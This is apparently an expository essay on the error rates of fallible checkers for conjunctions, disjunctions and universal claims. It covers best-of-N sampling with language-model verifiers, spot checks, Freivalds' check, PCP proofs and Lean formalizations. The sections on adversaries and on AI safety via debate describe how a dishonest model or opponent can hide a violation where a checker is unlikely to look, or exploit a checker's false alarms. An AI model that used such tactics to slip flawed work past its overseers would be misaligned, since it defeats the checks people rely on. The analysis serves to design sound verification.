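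The second checker must also differ from the first. *FUSE* (2026) shows that averaging repeated calls to the same checker leaves its balanced accuracy unchanged. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using language models for research in economic theory, acknowledges that a flawed lemma would go undetected if the proposer and the verifier both judged it correct. Shared errors are common among language models. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. With independent judges of the same average leniency, only about 15% of the answers would have fooled that many.

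A reader also needs to know how many candidates the proposer tried. Suppose the probability that exactly one of the 20 patents qualifies is 0.5, and otherwise none does. If someone who knows the patents names one without using the checker, and it passes, the probability that a qualifying patent exists rises to 0.90. If the proposer ran the checker on all 20 and reported one that passed, it rises only to 0.53. Lu's limit on the total risk of a false selection therefore counts every candidate submitted, including those the checker rejected.

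### Union-intersection tests

Statisticians call the OR rule a union-intersection test. *Familial inference* (2022) traces it to a 1953 paper by Roy and describes it as the opposite of Berger's intersection-union test. Its starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that none of several effects exists, and one significant result is enough to reject it. If no effect exists, 20 independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one significant result 64% of the time. By contrast, *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that the AND rule gives the researcher only one opportunity to err.

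The Bonferroni correction compensates for the extra opportunities for a false alarm by running each of M tests at level α/M. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) uses the union bound to show that the probability of at least one false alarm is then at most α.

To keep the false-acceptance rate for a 20-part disjunction at 0.10, the checker would need a = 0.005 on each part. If the errors were independent, 0.0053 would be enough, so 0.005 is only slightly stricter than necessary in that case. But a stricter checker usually rejects more true claims. If its false-rejection rate r rose from 0.05 to 0.30, it would miss a disjunction with one true part 27% of the time, because false passes would now rarely make up for the missed witness.

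Even a corrected test supports only the disjunction. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) discusses a comparison of men and women in biology, chemistry and physics in which only the biology result is significant. The union-intersection test then supports the claim that men and women differ in at least one subject. A claim about biology in particular rests on the biology test alone, which the paper argues needs no correction.

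*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) extends this argument to researchers who run many tests and report only the successful ones. It argues that leaving out the failures does not raise the error rate of the reported test. This is correct, because the chance that one test errs does not depend on how many others the researcher ran. But running more tests does raise the chance that the reader sees a false finding. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, each with a 5% error rate, the reader will see at least one false finding 64% of the time. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the researcher ran cannot tell this apart from a single test that succeeded.

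### The ceiling on correct acceptances

Checking more candidates makes it more likely that one passes, but it does not make an accepted candidate more likely to be correct. If each candidate is correct with probability π, Bayes' rule again gives the share of accepted candidates that are correct: π(1 − r)/s, where s = π(1 − r) + (1 − π)a is the probability that the checker accepts a candidate. For π = 0.01, the share is 0.0095/0.1085, or about 9%. This share does not depend on the number of candidates, so the probability that the search returns a correct one cannot exceed it, however many are checked.

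Iyengar's success formula shows how quickly a search approaches the ceiling. A proposer generates N candidates and submits one at random from those that pass, or none if none passes. This is equivalent to checking the candidates in random order and stopping at the first pass. Wherever that pass occurs, the candidate is correct with probability π(1 − r)/s, so the probability of submitting a correct one is

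[π(1 − r)/s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The second factor is the probability that at least one candidate passes. With π = 0.01, the running checker gives these results.

| Candidates | At least one is correct | At least one passes | The submitted one is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.44 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.079 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.088 |

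With 1,000 candidates, at least one is almost certainly correct, but the proposer still submits a wrong one 91% of the time. Reducing r, the rate at which the checker rejects correct candidates, to zero would barely raise the ceiling on the proposer's success rate. Requiring a second independent checker to pass the candidate would raise the ceiling to 48%, and adding a third would raise it to 90%. A single checker with r = 0.05 would need a false-acceptance rate, a, of about 0.0005 to reach 95%. If a is zero, the ceiling is 100% however often the checker rejects correct candidates, as long as it sometimes accepts one.

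The number of attempts can still be informative when nobody knows π. A long run of rejections suggests that correct candidates are rare, which makes the eventual pass more suspect. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a checker that accepts every correct answer, the expected probability that the first pass is false rises with the number of attempts it took.

### Experiments with repeated sampling

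Developers of language models often have a model produce many answers to a question and use a checker to choose one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 answers to 98.44% at 10,000. When the researchers chose one answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the method that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems solved. For formal proofs, software can check every candidate, so finding more correct answers directly increased the number of problems solved.

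Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on short programming tasks. Their checker was the set of tests supplied with each task, and they used a much larger set of hidden tests to decide whether an accepted program was correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on the HumanEval+ benchmark and 50 on MBPP+. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the supplied tests contained only whole numbers.

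Many of the weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o, then a leading model, with any number of attempts, because the share of their accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. The researchers also gave each correct accepted program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best strategy for all four models in the analysis was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing was free.

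Wrong programs made up a growing share of acceptances as the attempts continued, although each attempt was independent of the last. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the models solving the easy tasks early, which leaves mostly hard ones for later attempts. In their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The programs written for easy tasks are correct 87% of the time, and those for hard tasks 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. After one rejection, the probability that the task is hard rises from 0.42 to 0.83. The share of accepted programs that are wrong rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third.

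Rao and colleagues found a similar rise in mathematics. They had the model Qwen3-8B answer each problem up to eight times, and a program accepted any solution whose final answer matched the reference answer, so a lucky guess could pass. Mathematicians with doctorates then judged 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group each came from.

| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions that experts judged wrong |
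|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. The first group also left out problems on which both of the first two solutions passed, so it lacked the easiest ones. Two language models that judged 1,000 solutions from each group found the same trend but far fewer errors, at most 24% in the last group.

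The false-acceptance rate also depends on the proposer of the candidates. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that more of the accepted programs were wrong when the model was weaker, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its mistakes, only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its mistakes, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. Anyone who relies on a measured value of a should therefore measure it again when the proposer changes.

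Iyengar also used small samples and a version of the success formula that allows for differences in difficulty to predict results for up to 8,192 attempts. With a simulated checker, the predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a curve that continued the early trend. The formula's advantage was much smaller with real tests of competitive programming solutions, where the errors were 2.1 and 2.8 points.

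When the checker gives scores and the proposer submits the highest-scoring candidate, the ceiling depends instead on how many of the top-scoring candidates are correct. In Iyengar's data, this method chose a correct answer for 86–93% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with about 81% for judges that only accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it chose a correct answer for about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge.

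### True disjunctions without a known witness

Some disjunctions are well supported even though nobody can say which part is true. Kyburg's lottery is an extreme case, since some ticket will certainly win but no particular ticket is likely to. In a milder case from a biography, reliable records show that the chemist won a prize exactly once between 1950 and 1969 but do not give the year. If all 20 years are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.05. A checker that accepts only claims with a probability above 0.5 rejects every year, so the OR rule rejects a disjunction that is certainly true.

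Each of the 20 rejections is reasonable, and 19 of them are correct. The OR rule's low false-rejection rate depended on the checker recognising a true part 95% of the time. The evidence here does not distinguish the true year from the others, so the checker always rejects it and r is 1. A careless checker might still accept the disjunction, but only by wrongly accepting one of the other years.

Keeping the probabilities instead of turning them into verdicts avoids this mistake. The Boole–Fréchet limits for a disjunction are

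max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one part) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

A disjunction of 20 parts, each with probability 0.05, can have a probability anywhere from 0.05 to 1. If the parts were independent, it would be 0.64. Here the parts are years, which exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to 1. Software that scores a disjunction by its highest-scoring part would give 0.05, the lowest possible value.

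Mathematics also has disjunctions of this kind. A non-constructive proof shows that something exists without producing an example. One well-known proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let x be √2 raised to the power √2. If x is rational, it is itself an example, because √2 is irrational. If x is irrational, then x raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals √2 squared, which is 2. One of the two examples must work, but the proof does not establish which. The Gelfond–Schneider theorem of 1934 implies that x is irrational, so the second example is the valid one.

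A checker that searched this proof for support for either example would find none and reject a valid result. It should instead check the steps of the argument. The proof is then the certificate, and the AND rule applies to its steps.

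## Why universal claims resist spot checks

Suppose the chemist published tables of 10,000 measurements, and her editor claims that every one of them matches her notebooks. This universal claim is a conjunction with 10,000 parts, too many for most people to check in full. The usual shortcut is a spot check, in which a checker compares a random sample of the measurements with the notebooks, and the editor accepts the claim if the whole sample passes.

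A spot check of 300 out of 10,000 measurements will probably miss a single wrong one, even if the checker never errs. The sample leaves out 9,700 measurements, so the check misses the wrong one 97% of the time. To catch it 95% of the time, the checker would have to examine 9,500 measurements.

More generally, suppose that d of N cases violate the claim and the checker examines m different cases at random. The first case is sound with probability (N − d)/N. If it is, the second is sound with probability (N − d − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these gives

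A universal claim about N items is false if even one item violates it, but a spot check reveals this only if the sample includes a violation. If d items violate the claim and m items are sampled at random without replacement, then P(no violation in the sample) = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − m + 1)/(N − m + 1) ≈ (1 − d/N)ᵐ.

The approximation is exact if the checker may draw the same case twice, and it is close whenever the sample is a small part of the whole. A fallible checker can also draw a violation and accept it. On each draw, it catches a violation with probability (1 − a)d/N, so

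P(the checker catches no violation) ≈ [1 − (1 − a)d/N]ᵐ.

With 300 checks of 10,000 cases, the approximations give these probabilities of missing every violation.

| Violations among 10,000 | Perfect checker | Checker with a = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

The checker's false acceptances make little difference here. The spot check fails on rare violations because it seldom looks at them.

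### "Few violations" and "no violations"

A clean sample does support an upper limit on the violation rate. If a share p of the cases are violations, a perfect checker finds none in m draws with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", which says that after m clean cases, the violation rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a clean sample would occur at most 5% of the time. For example, if none of 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect, its rate is probably below 1 in 500.

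If a checker finds no errors in 300 randomly sampled measurements, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at 1%. If the checker misses one error in ten, the limit rises to about 1.1%. In a set of 10,000 measurements, even a 1% rate would mean 100 errors. Lowering the limit to one error in 10,000 would require 30,000 draws under the same rule, three times as many as there are measurements.

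A clean sample can therefore be strong evidence that errors are few but almost no evidence that there are none. Suppose the editor thinks it equally likely that the tables are flawless and that they contain 100 errors. A clean sample of 300 raises the probability that they are flawless from 50% to 95%. If the alternative is a single error, the same sample raises it only to 51%. Knowing that errors are few may be enough for someone computing an average from the tables, but not for someone whose argument depends on there being none.

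The contrast is even sharper under a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, which treats every possible rate of success as equally likely before the first observation. After m clean cases, the probability that the next case is clean is (m + 1)/(m + 2), which is 99.7% for m = 300. On the same assumption, the probability that all N cases are clean is (m + 1)/(N + 1), or 3% for N = 10,000. For an endless list of cases, this probability is zero, however long the clean run. The assumption makes universal claims unlikely from the start, since it gives a set of 10,000 cases only a 1 in 10,001 chance of being flawless before any are checked. An editor with good reason to expect flawless tables would get a higher figure, but most of that confidence would come from the prior and not from the sample.

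### False alarms

We have assumed so far that the checker never rejects a correct measurement. If it rejects correct measurements at a rate of r = 0.05, it will raise about 15 false alarms in 300 checks of a flawless set, and it will pass all 300 only about once in five million attempts. An editor who required every check to pass would therefore reject almost every flawless table.

Counting the alarms doesn't help much either. One wrong measurement among the 10,000 raises the expected number of alarms from 15 to 15.03, while chance typically moves the count up or down by about four. Even 100 wrong measurements raise the expected number only to 17.6. With 1,000, it rises to about 40, and the count becomes informative.

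Someone therefore has to re-examine every alarm with a more reliable method, such as having a second person read the notebook entry. Fifteen re-examinations take little work, but they only remove the false alarms, and the sample still misses a lone error 97% of the time. Checking all 10,000 measurements would produce about 500 false alarms, and the checker would still miss the lone error one time in ten.

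### One counterexample is enough

The editor's claim is false if even one measurement differs from the notebook, so 9,999 correct ones don't prove it. A measurement that differs is a counterexample, which is a witness for the claim's negation, "at least one measurement does not match". Checking a counterexample takes one comparison, however large the tables are. Negation swaps the two error rates, so the checker in the running example confirms a real counterexample 90% of the time and a spurious one 5% of the time.

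Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, illustrate the asymmetry with a conference schedule. A language model draws up the schedule and asserts that it has no conflicts, but one speaker, Lee, has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The organizer can reject the whole schedule by comparing only these two entries. Accepting it is much harder, because every other requirement also has to hold.

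### When an adversary places the violation

Someone may also have placed the violation deliberately. The 97% figure still holds as long as the checker draws the cases at random and the adversary cannot predict the draws. But if the editor always checks the first 300 rows, an adversary can put a false measurement in row 301 and be sure that the check will miss it.

Random draws don't protect the editor from an adversary who adapts in other ways. A forger may need only one error, which a sample is less likely to catch than the 100 a careless typist might leave. The forger can also choose an error that the checker tends to overlook, such as a 3 in place of a smudged 8. The relevant false-acceptance rate is then the rate for that kind of error, which may be close to 1, rather than the checker's average.

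Zhang and colleagues calculate how many random checks would protect the organizer against any strategy the model might use. Their schedule has ten sessions. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, which gives 10 requirements. Each of the 45 pairs of sessions must avoid both a clash of speakers and a clash of rooms, which gives another 90, for a total of 100. The organizer lists these requirements before questioning the model, so the model's answers cannot change what the organizer checks. In each round, the organizer draws one requirement at random, with repeats allowed, and checks it correctly with probability at least 0.9.

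If the schedule has a conflict, a round exposes it with probability at least 0.9 × 1/100 = 0.009. A faulty schedule therefore passes n rounds with probability at most 0.991ⁿ. For this to be no more than 5%, n must be at least

ln 20 / (−ln 0.991) = 2.9957 / 0.00904 = 331.4,

so the organizer needs 332 passed checks for a list of 100 requirements. With a limit of 20 checks, the guaranteed chance of finding a conflict is only about 17%. The organizer may also prefer to follow up suspicious answers and draw at random in only a fifth of the rounds, on average. The number then rises to 1,663, because the guarantee gives no credit for the follow-up questions.

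Random drawing is wasteful here because it repeats requirements. After 332 draws, three or four of the 100 will typically still be unchecked. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an organizer who made no mistakes could determine whether the schedule is valid by checking each requirement once. Even the checker in the running example could go through the list twice, using 200 checks, and accept a faulty schedule at most 1% of the time if its errors on the two rounds were independent. A guarantee from random draws is useful mainly when the list is too long to check in full, but the number of draws it requires grows in proportion to the length of the list.

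### Paying an opponent to look

Someone who knows the subject can search for a counterexample much more efficiently than someone who checks a random sample. A rival chemist would start with the measurements that fit the author's theory suspiciously well. If the rival finds an existing error 90% of the time, then finding none is ten times as likely when the tables are flawless as when they contain an error. Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 is only 1.03 times as likely when the tables are flawless. The rival's silence is such strong evidence only if the rival has had time to look and would be rewarded for reporting an error.

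*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge, who decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning, which gives it a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues regard whether that holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

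In one of their examples, an opponent leads the judge to an error that is hard to point to directly. Suppose the first system claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, one more than the true number. The judge cannot count them all, and no single number is an obvious counterexample. But the judge can ask the system how many are below 500,000 and subtract to get the number above. Because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first system then has to divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Doubling the range would add only one round.

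The judge has little to do, but the opponent has to be reliable. If the opponent disputes a correct count in any round, the first system can give correct answers from then on and win. An opponent who chooses correctly 99% of the time in each round would get through all 20 rounds without a mistake only 82% of the time.

An opponent may also exploit the checker's mistakes. An opponent who can privately run the checker on a flawless set of 10,000 measurements can easily find one of its roughly 500 false alarms and present it as a counterexample. This is like the search for a passing witness, except that the checker wrongly rejects a measurement instead of wrongly accepting a witness, and the same remedy works. If a second checker with independent errors must confirm the one counterexample the opponent submits, the probability of rejecting a flawless set falls back to 5%.

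Experiments offer some support for having an opponent. Zhang and colleagues cite several in which human or model judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposing answers than when a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. When human judges heard from only one model, many of their errors arose because the model obscured the relevant evidence.

### A proof as a witness

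A proof can establish a universal claim without examining each case. Like a witness, it is a finite object that one person can offer and another can check, even if there are infinitely many cases. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. No number of failed attempts to find a solution could prove this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes translating a proof of the theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

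The classification of finite simple groups is a universal claim, and the lack of new examples was once a poor guide to whether the list was complete. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, in which each can be undone and the result of doing any two in succession is also in the collection. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification states that each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Émile Mathieu found five of the exceptions in the 1860s and 1870s, and nearly a century passed before Zvonimir Janko found another in 1965. The other 20 were found later.

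The original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. A proof that long is itself a very long conjunction. Even if each page independently had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a gap, the probability of no gaps would be about 3 in 10 million.

In October 2026, the company Axiom published a fully computer-checked version of the proof. Dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. If each of these was on a single page, a perfect reader who spot-checked 300 of the 15,000 pages would have had an even chance of seeing none of them.

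The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key component of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depends. The counterexamples invalidated that proof but did not disprove the theorem, which Axiom proved in a different way.

A checker for proofs of this size needs an extremely low error rate. If it wrongly rejected only one line in a billion, it would still reject a correct proof of 43.1 million lines about 4% of the time. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the kernel checked every logical step of the classification. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines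 to check new results* notes, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, so checking a proof with more than one gives some protection.

The kernel cannot judge whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so humans must make that one comparison instead of checking millions of steps. Five physicists assessed a proof announced by OpenAI that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the roughly million-line Lean version corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

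A Lean file may also certify a different argument from the one in print. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem. If he is right, the theorem is secure, but the kernel did not check the argument in the paper.

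### Making one error visible almost everywhere

Random checks work well when a false claim has many counterexamples, and restating the claim can sometimes guarantee this. For example, the false claim that 221 is prime means that no whole number from 2 to 220 divides it. The only counterexamples are 13 and 17, so a number chosen at random from that range disproves the claim less than 1% of the time. But if n is prime, then b raised to the power n − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, for every whole number b from 1 to n − 1. For n = 221, this condition fails for 204 of the 220 values of b, so a single random value disproves the claim 93% of the time. A few composite numbers, such as 561, satisfy the condition for every b with which they share no factor, so practical tests use a stricter condition.

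Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check of this kind for matrix products in 1977. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To get the entry in row j and column k of the product AB, one multiplies each number in row j of A by the corresponding number in column k of B and adds the results. If A, B and C are 100 × 100 matrices, the claim that AB = C joins 10,000 claims with "and", one for each entry of C. Spot-checking 300 random entries would miss a single wrong one 97% of the time.

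1. Toss a coin 100 times to make a random column t of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by t, then multiply A by the result. This gives ABt without the need to work out AB.
3. Multiply C by t.
4. Reject the claim if the two resulting columns differ.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but C has 51 in place of 50. The check compares A(Bt) with Ct. If t is (1, 1), then Bt is (11, 15) and A(Bt) is (41, 93), but Ct is (41, 94), so the check detects the error. It also detects the error if t is (0, 1), but not if t is (1, 0) or (0, 0), because these multiply the column with the wrong entry by 0.

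If AB = C, the two columns always agree. If not, they differ at least half the time, no matter how many entries are wrong or where they are. To see why, let D = AB − C, and suppose that its entry in row j and column k is not zero. Fix every digit of t except the kth. Changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the jth number in Dt by the nonzero entry, so the number is nonzero, and the columns differ, for at least one of the digit's two equally likely values. C must be fixed before the coin tosses, since someone who knew t could make up a false C that passes.

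One round of Freivalds' check multiplies a matrix by a column three times. Each of these takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 multiplications of numbers, for a total of 30,000. Checking 300 separate entries, at 100 multiplications each, takes the same work but catches a lone error 3% of the time, compared with at least 50% for Freivalds' check. Ten rounds have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing an error, while checking 3,000 separate entries misses a lone error 70% of the time.

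Multiplying the matrices again would take a million multiplications by the school method. Faster methods exist, but Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI proved a limit in November 2026. For n × n matrices, the work of even the fastest method must grow roughly as n to the power 9/4, while Freivalds' check grows only as n².

The running checker shows the advantage over ordinary spot checks. The table lists how many passed checks would limit false acceptance to 5%.

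| Method | Chance that one check exposes a false claim | Passed checks needed | Chance that a true claim passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, one random requirement at a time | 0.009 | 332 | 4 in 100 million |
| Matrix product, one random entry at a time | 0.00009 | about 33,300 | practically zero |
| Matrix product, Freivalds' check | 0.45 | 6 | 0.74 |

The first column gives the lowest chance the method guarantees that a single check will find a violation. For the first two rows, this is the chance when there is only one violation. By the rule of three, the number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by this chance. Fewer checks also mean fewer false alarms, so more true claims pass.

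Freivalds' check relies on the special structure of matrix products, which a conference schedule lacks. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that something similar is possible for every formal proof. Anyone who has a formal proof can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of its letters, at random places, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and if the statement is false, any text offered as a proof of it fails with a probability of at least 99%. The rewritten proof is longer, but its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the original length.

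The central idea is to spread every part of the proof over the whole text, which polynomials can do. For example, a list of 10,000 numbers determines a polynomial of degree at most 9,999 that passes through them, in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by the prime 1,000,003. Evaluating that polynomial at all 1,000,003 points gives a longer list. Changing one number in the original list produces a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than 9,999 points, so the two long lists differ in at least 99% of places.

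A dishonest author might write a text that doesn't follow such a polynomial, so the checker must also test for this by reading a few random places. Much of the difficulty in proving the theorem comes from this test. As with Freivalds' check, the author must fix the text before the checker chooses where to read. The theorem makes proofs quicker to check but doesn't help find them, because the author needs a complete proof to rewrite.

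## Claims that mix "and" with "or"

"She either studied and taught in Leipzig, or studied and taught in Zurich" has the form (A and B) or (C and D). We can find the probability that a checker accepts a claim like this by working outwards from the innermost brackets. We multiply the probabilities of passing at each "and", multiply the probabilities of failing at each "or", and swap passing and failing at each "not".

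Suppose A and B are true and C and D are false. In the running example, A and B both pass with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, and C and D both pass with probability 0.10² = 0.01. The checker wrongly rejects the claim only if neither pair passes, which has probability 0.0975 × 0.99 = 0.097.

A mixed claim has no single false-rejection or false-acceptance rate, because both depend on which parts are true. The table compares this form with (A or B) and (C or D), which uses the same four checks. The rows cover every combination of true and false parts, up to relabelling.

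| True parts | (A and B) or (C and D) | (A or B) and (C or D) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | false rejection 0.010 | false rejection 0.005 |
| A, B and C | false rejection 0.088 | false rejection 0.047 |
| A and B | false rejection 0.097 | false acceptance 0.190 |
| A and C | false acceptance 0.181 | false rejection 0.088 |
| A | false acceptance 0.104 | false acceptance 0.181 |
| None | false acceptance 0.020 | false acceptance 0.036 |

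If each part is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others, (A and B) or (C and D) has an average false-rejection rate of 0.079 and an average false-acceptance rate of 0.129. For (A or B) and (C or D), the averages are 0.061 and 0.163.

The difference comes from the number of ways to reach each verdict. Two pairs of passes are enough to accept (A and B) or (C and D): A and B, or C and D. Four pairs are enough to accept (A or B) and (C or D): A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D. More ways to accept a claim mean more false acceptances and fewer false rejections. Reliability engineers use the same idea for machines, as *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) explains. A "path set" is a set of components that keeps the system working even if all the others fail, and a "cut set" is a set whose failure stops the system even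 if all the others work.

When all four parts are true or all four are false, both arrangements make fewer errors of each kind than a single check, which errs 5% or 10% of the time. Moore and Shannon applied this principle to electrical switches in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (1956).

Working outwards from the brackets gives the right answer only if each part appears once. In (A and B) or (A and C), if all three parts are true, a single mistake about A makes the checker reject both halves. The checker rejects the whole claim 5.2% of the time, but treating the halves as independent would give 1.0%. Rewriting the claim as A and (B or C), or calculating separately for each verdict on A, gives the correct figure.

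Software that evaluates such formulas also has to handle missing verdicts. *TRUST Agents* treats an uncertain part as "unknown" and marks the whole claim unknown only when the other parts don't settle it. For example, "true or unknown" is true, but "true and unknown" is unknown. It also rewrites "if A then B" as "(not A) or B". Its fallback is a majority vote, which ignores the connectives and would reject a ten-part "or" with only one true part.

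Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, used a language model only to score the parts and an optimisation program to apply the logic. Each question had four possible answers that joined two parts with "and", "or" or "neither/nor", and exactly one answer was valid. For example, you can write on a whiteboard with "a marker and a dry-erase pen" but not with "a marker and chalk". The program selected the set of true and false parts that best fitted the model's scores while making exactly one answer valid. If the model gave chalk a score of 0.55 and the pen 0.60, a cut-off of 0.5 would accept both, but the program could accept only one and would select the pen.

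On two benchmarks, this method raised macro-F1, an average score for correct classification, from 48.3 to 77.0 and from 47.6 to 75.6 out of 100. The largest gains were on "neither/nor", where the score rose from 13.9 to 76.8 on one benchmark and from 15.2 to 73.4 on the other. Splitting may not account for all of the improvement, because the program also enforced the rule of one valid answer and the researchers adjusted the scores using training examples.

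### Decisive parts

A part is decisive if reversing its verdict alone would reverse the verdict on the whole claim. If A and B pass and C and D fail, then A and B are each decisive for (A and B) or (C and D), but C and D are not. If all four pass, no part is decisive.

Mathematicians call such a part "pivotal", and *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) defines its "influence" as the probability that it is pivotal. Reliability engineers call the same quantity Birnbaum importance, which *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) defines as the probability that a component is critical to whether the system works. *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) applies the idea to decisions that combine several test items, and treats it as a warning sign if one item has disproportionate influence.

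This probability determines how much a better check is worth. If the checker's errors are independent, changing the probability that a part passes by δ changes the probability that the whole claim passes by

δ × P(the part is decisive),

for a formula without "not" in which the part appears once. The part's own verdict matters only when the other verdicts leave the outcome open.

Suppose again that A and B are true and C and D are false. A is decisive for (A and B) or (C and D) if B passes and C and D do not both pass, which has probability 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. C is decisive if D passes and A and B do not both pass, which has probability 0.10 × 0.0975 = 0.01. Although the original checker is twice as likely to be wrong about C as about A, only a perfect check of A would reduce the false-rejection rate, from 9.65% to 4.95%. A perfect check of C would raise it slightly, to 9.75%, because the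 original checker sometimes accepts the true combined claim only by wrongly accepting both C and D.

Rechecking the least certain part first is a good rule for "and" but not for "or". Suppose three parts pass with probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80. In an "and" claim, a part is decisive when the other two pass, so the part at 0.80 is decisive most often, with probability 0.94. In an "or" claim, a part is decisive when the other two fail, so the part at 0.99 is decisive most often, with probability 0.01, compared with 0.0005 for the part at 0.80.

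### A worst-case score for conclusions

Schreiber and Amsterdamer study the same problem in databases, where an analyst draws conclusions from a verification tool's labels. In their example, ten records each name a company founded by the same person. If the tool labels all ten "correct", every label has to be wrong to overturn the conclusion that this person is a founder. If it labels all ten "incorrect", any one wrong label overturns the conclusion that the person is not a founder.

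An expert should therefore not choose which labels to recheck by uncertainty alone. If one founder record is almost certainly correct, rechecking the other nine wastes effort, however doubtful they are.

To measure how far a conclusion can be trusted, Schreiber and Amsterdamer propose the Maximal Error Score (MES). They consider every assignment of "true" and "false" to the records that would make the conclusion wrong. For each, they calculate the probability that the tool would produce exactly the labels it did. The MES is the highest of these probabilities:

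MES = max [product of (1 − e) over the right labels × product of e over the wrong labels],

where e is the error probability of each label, whether the record is true or false. The calculation needs no prior probabilities for the records.

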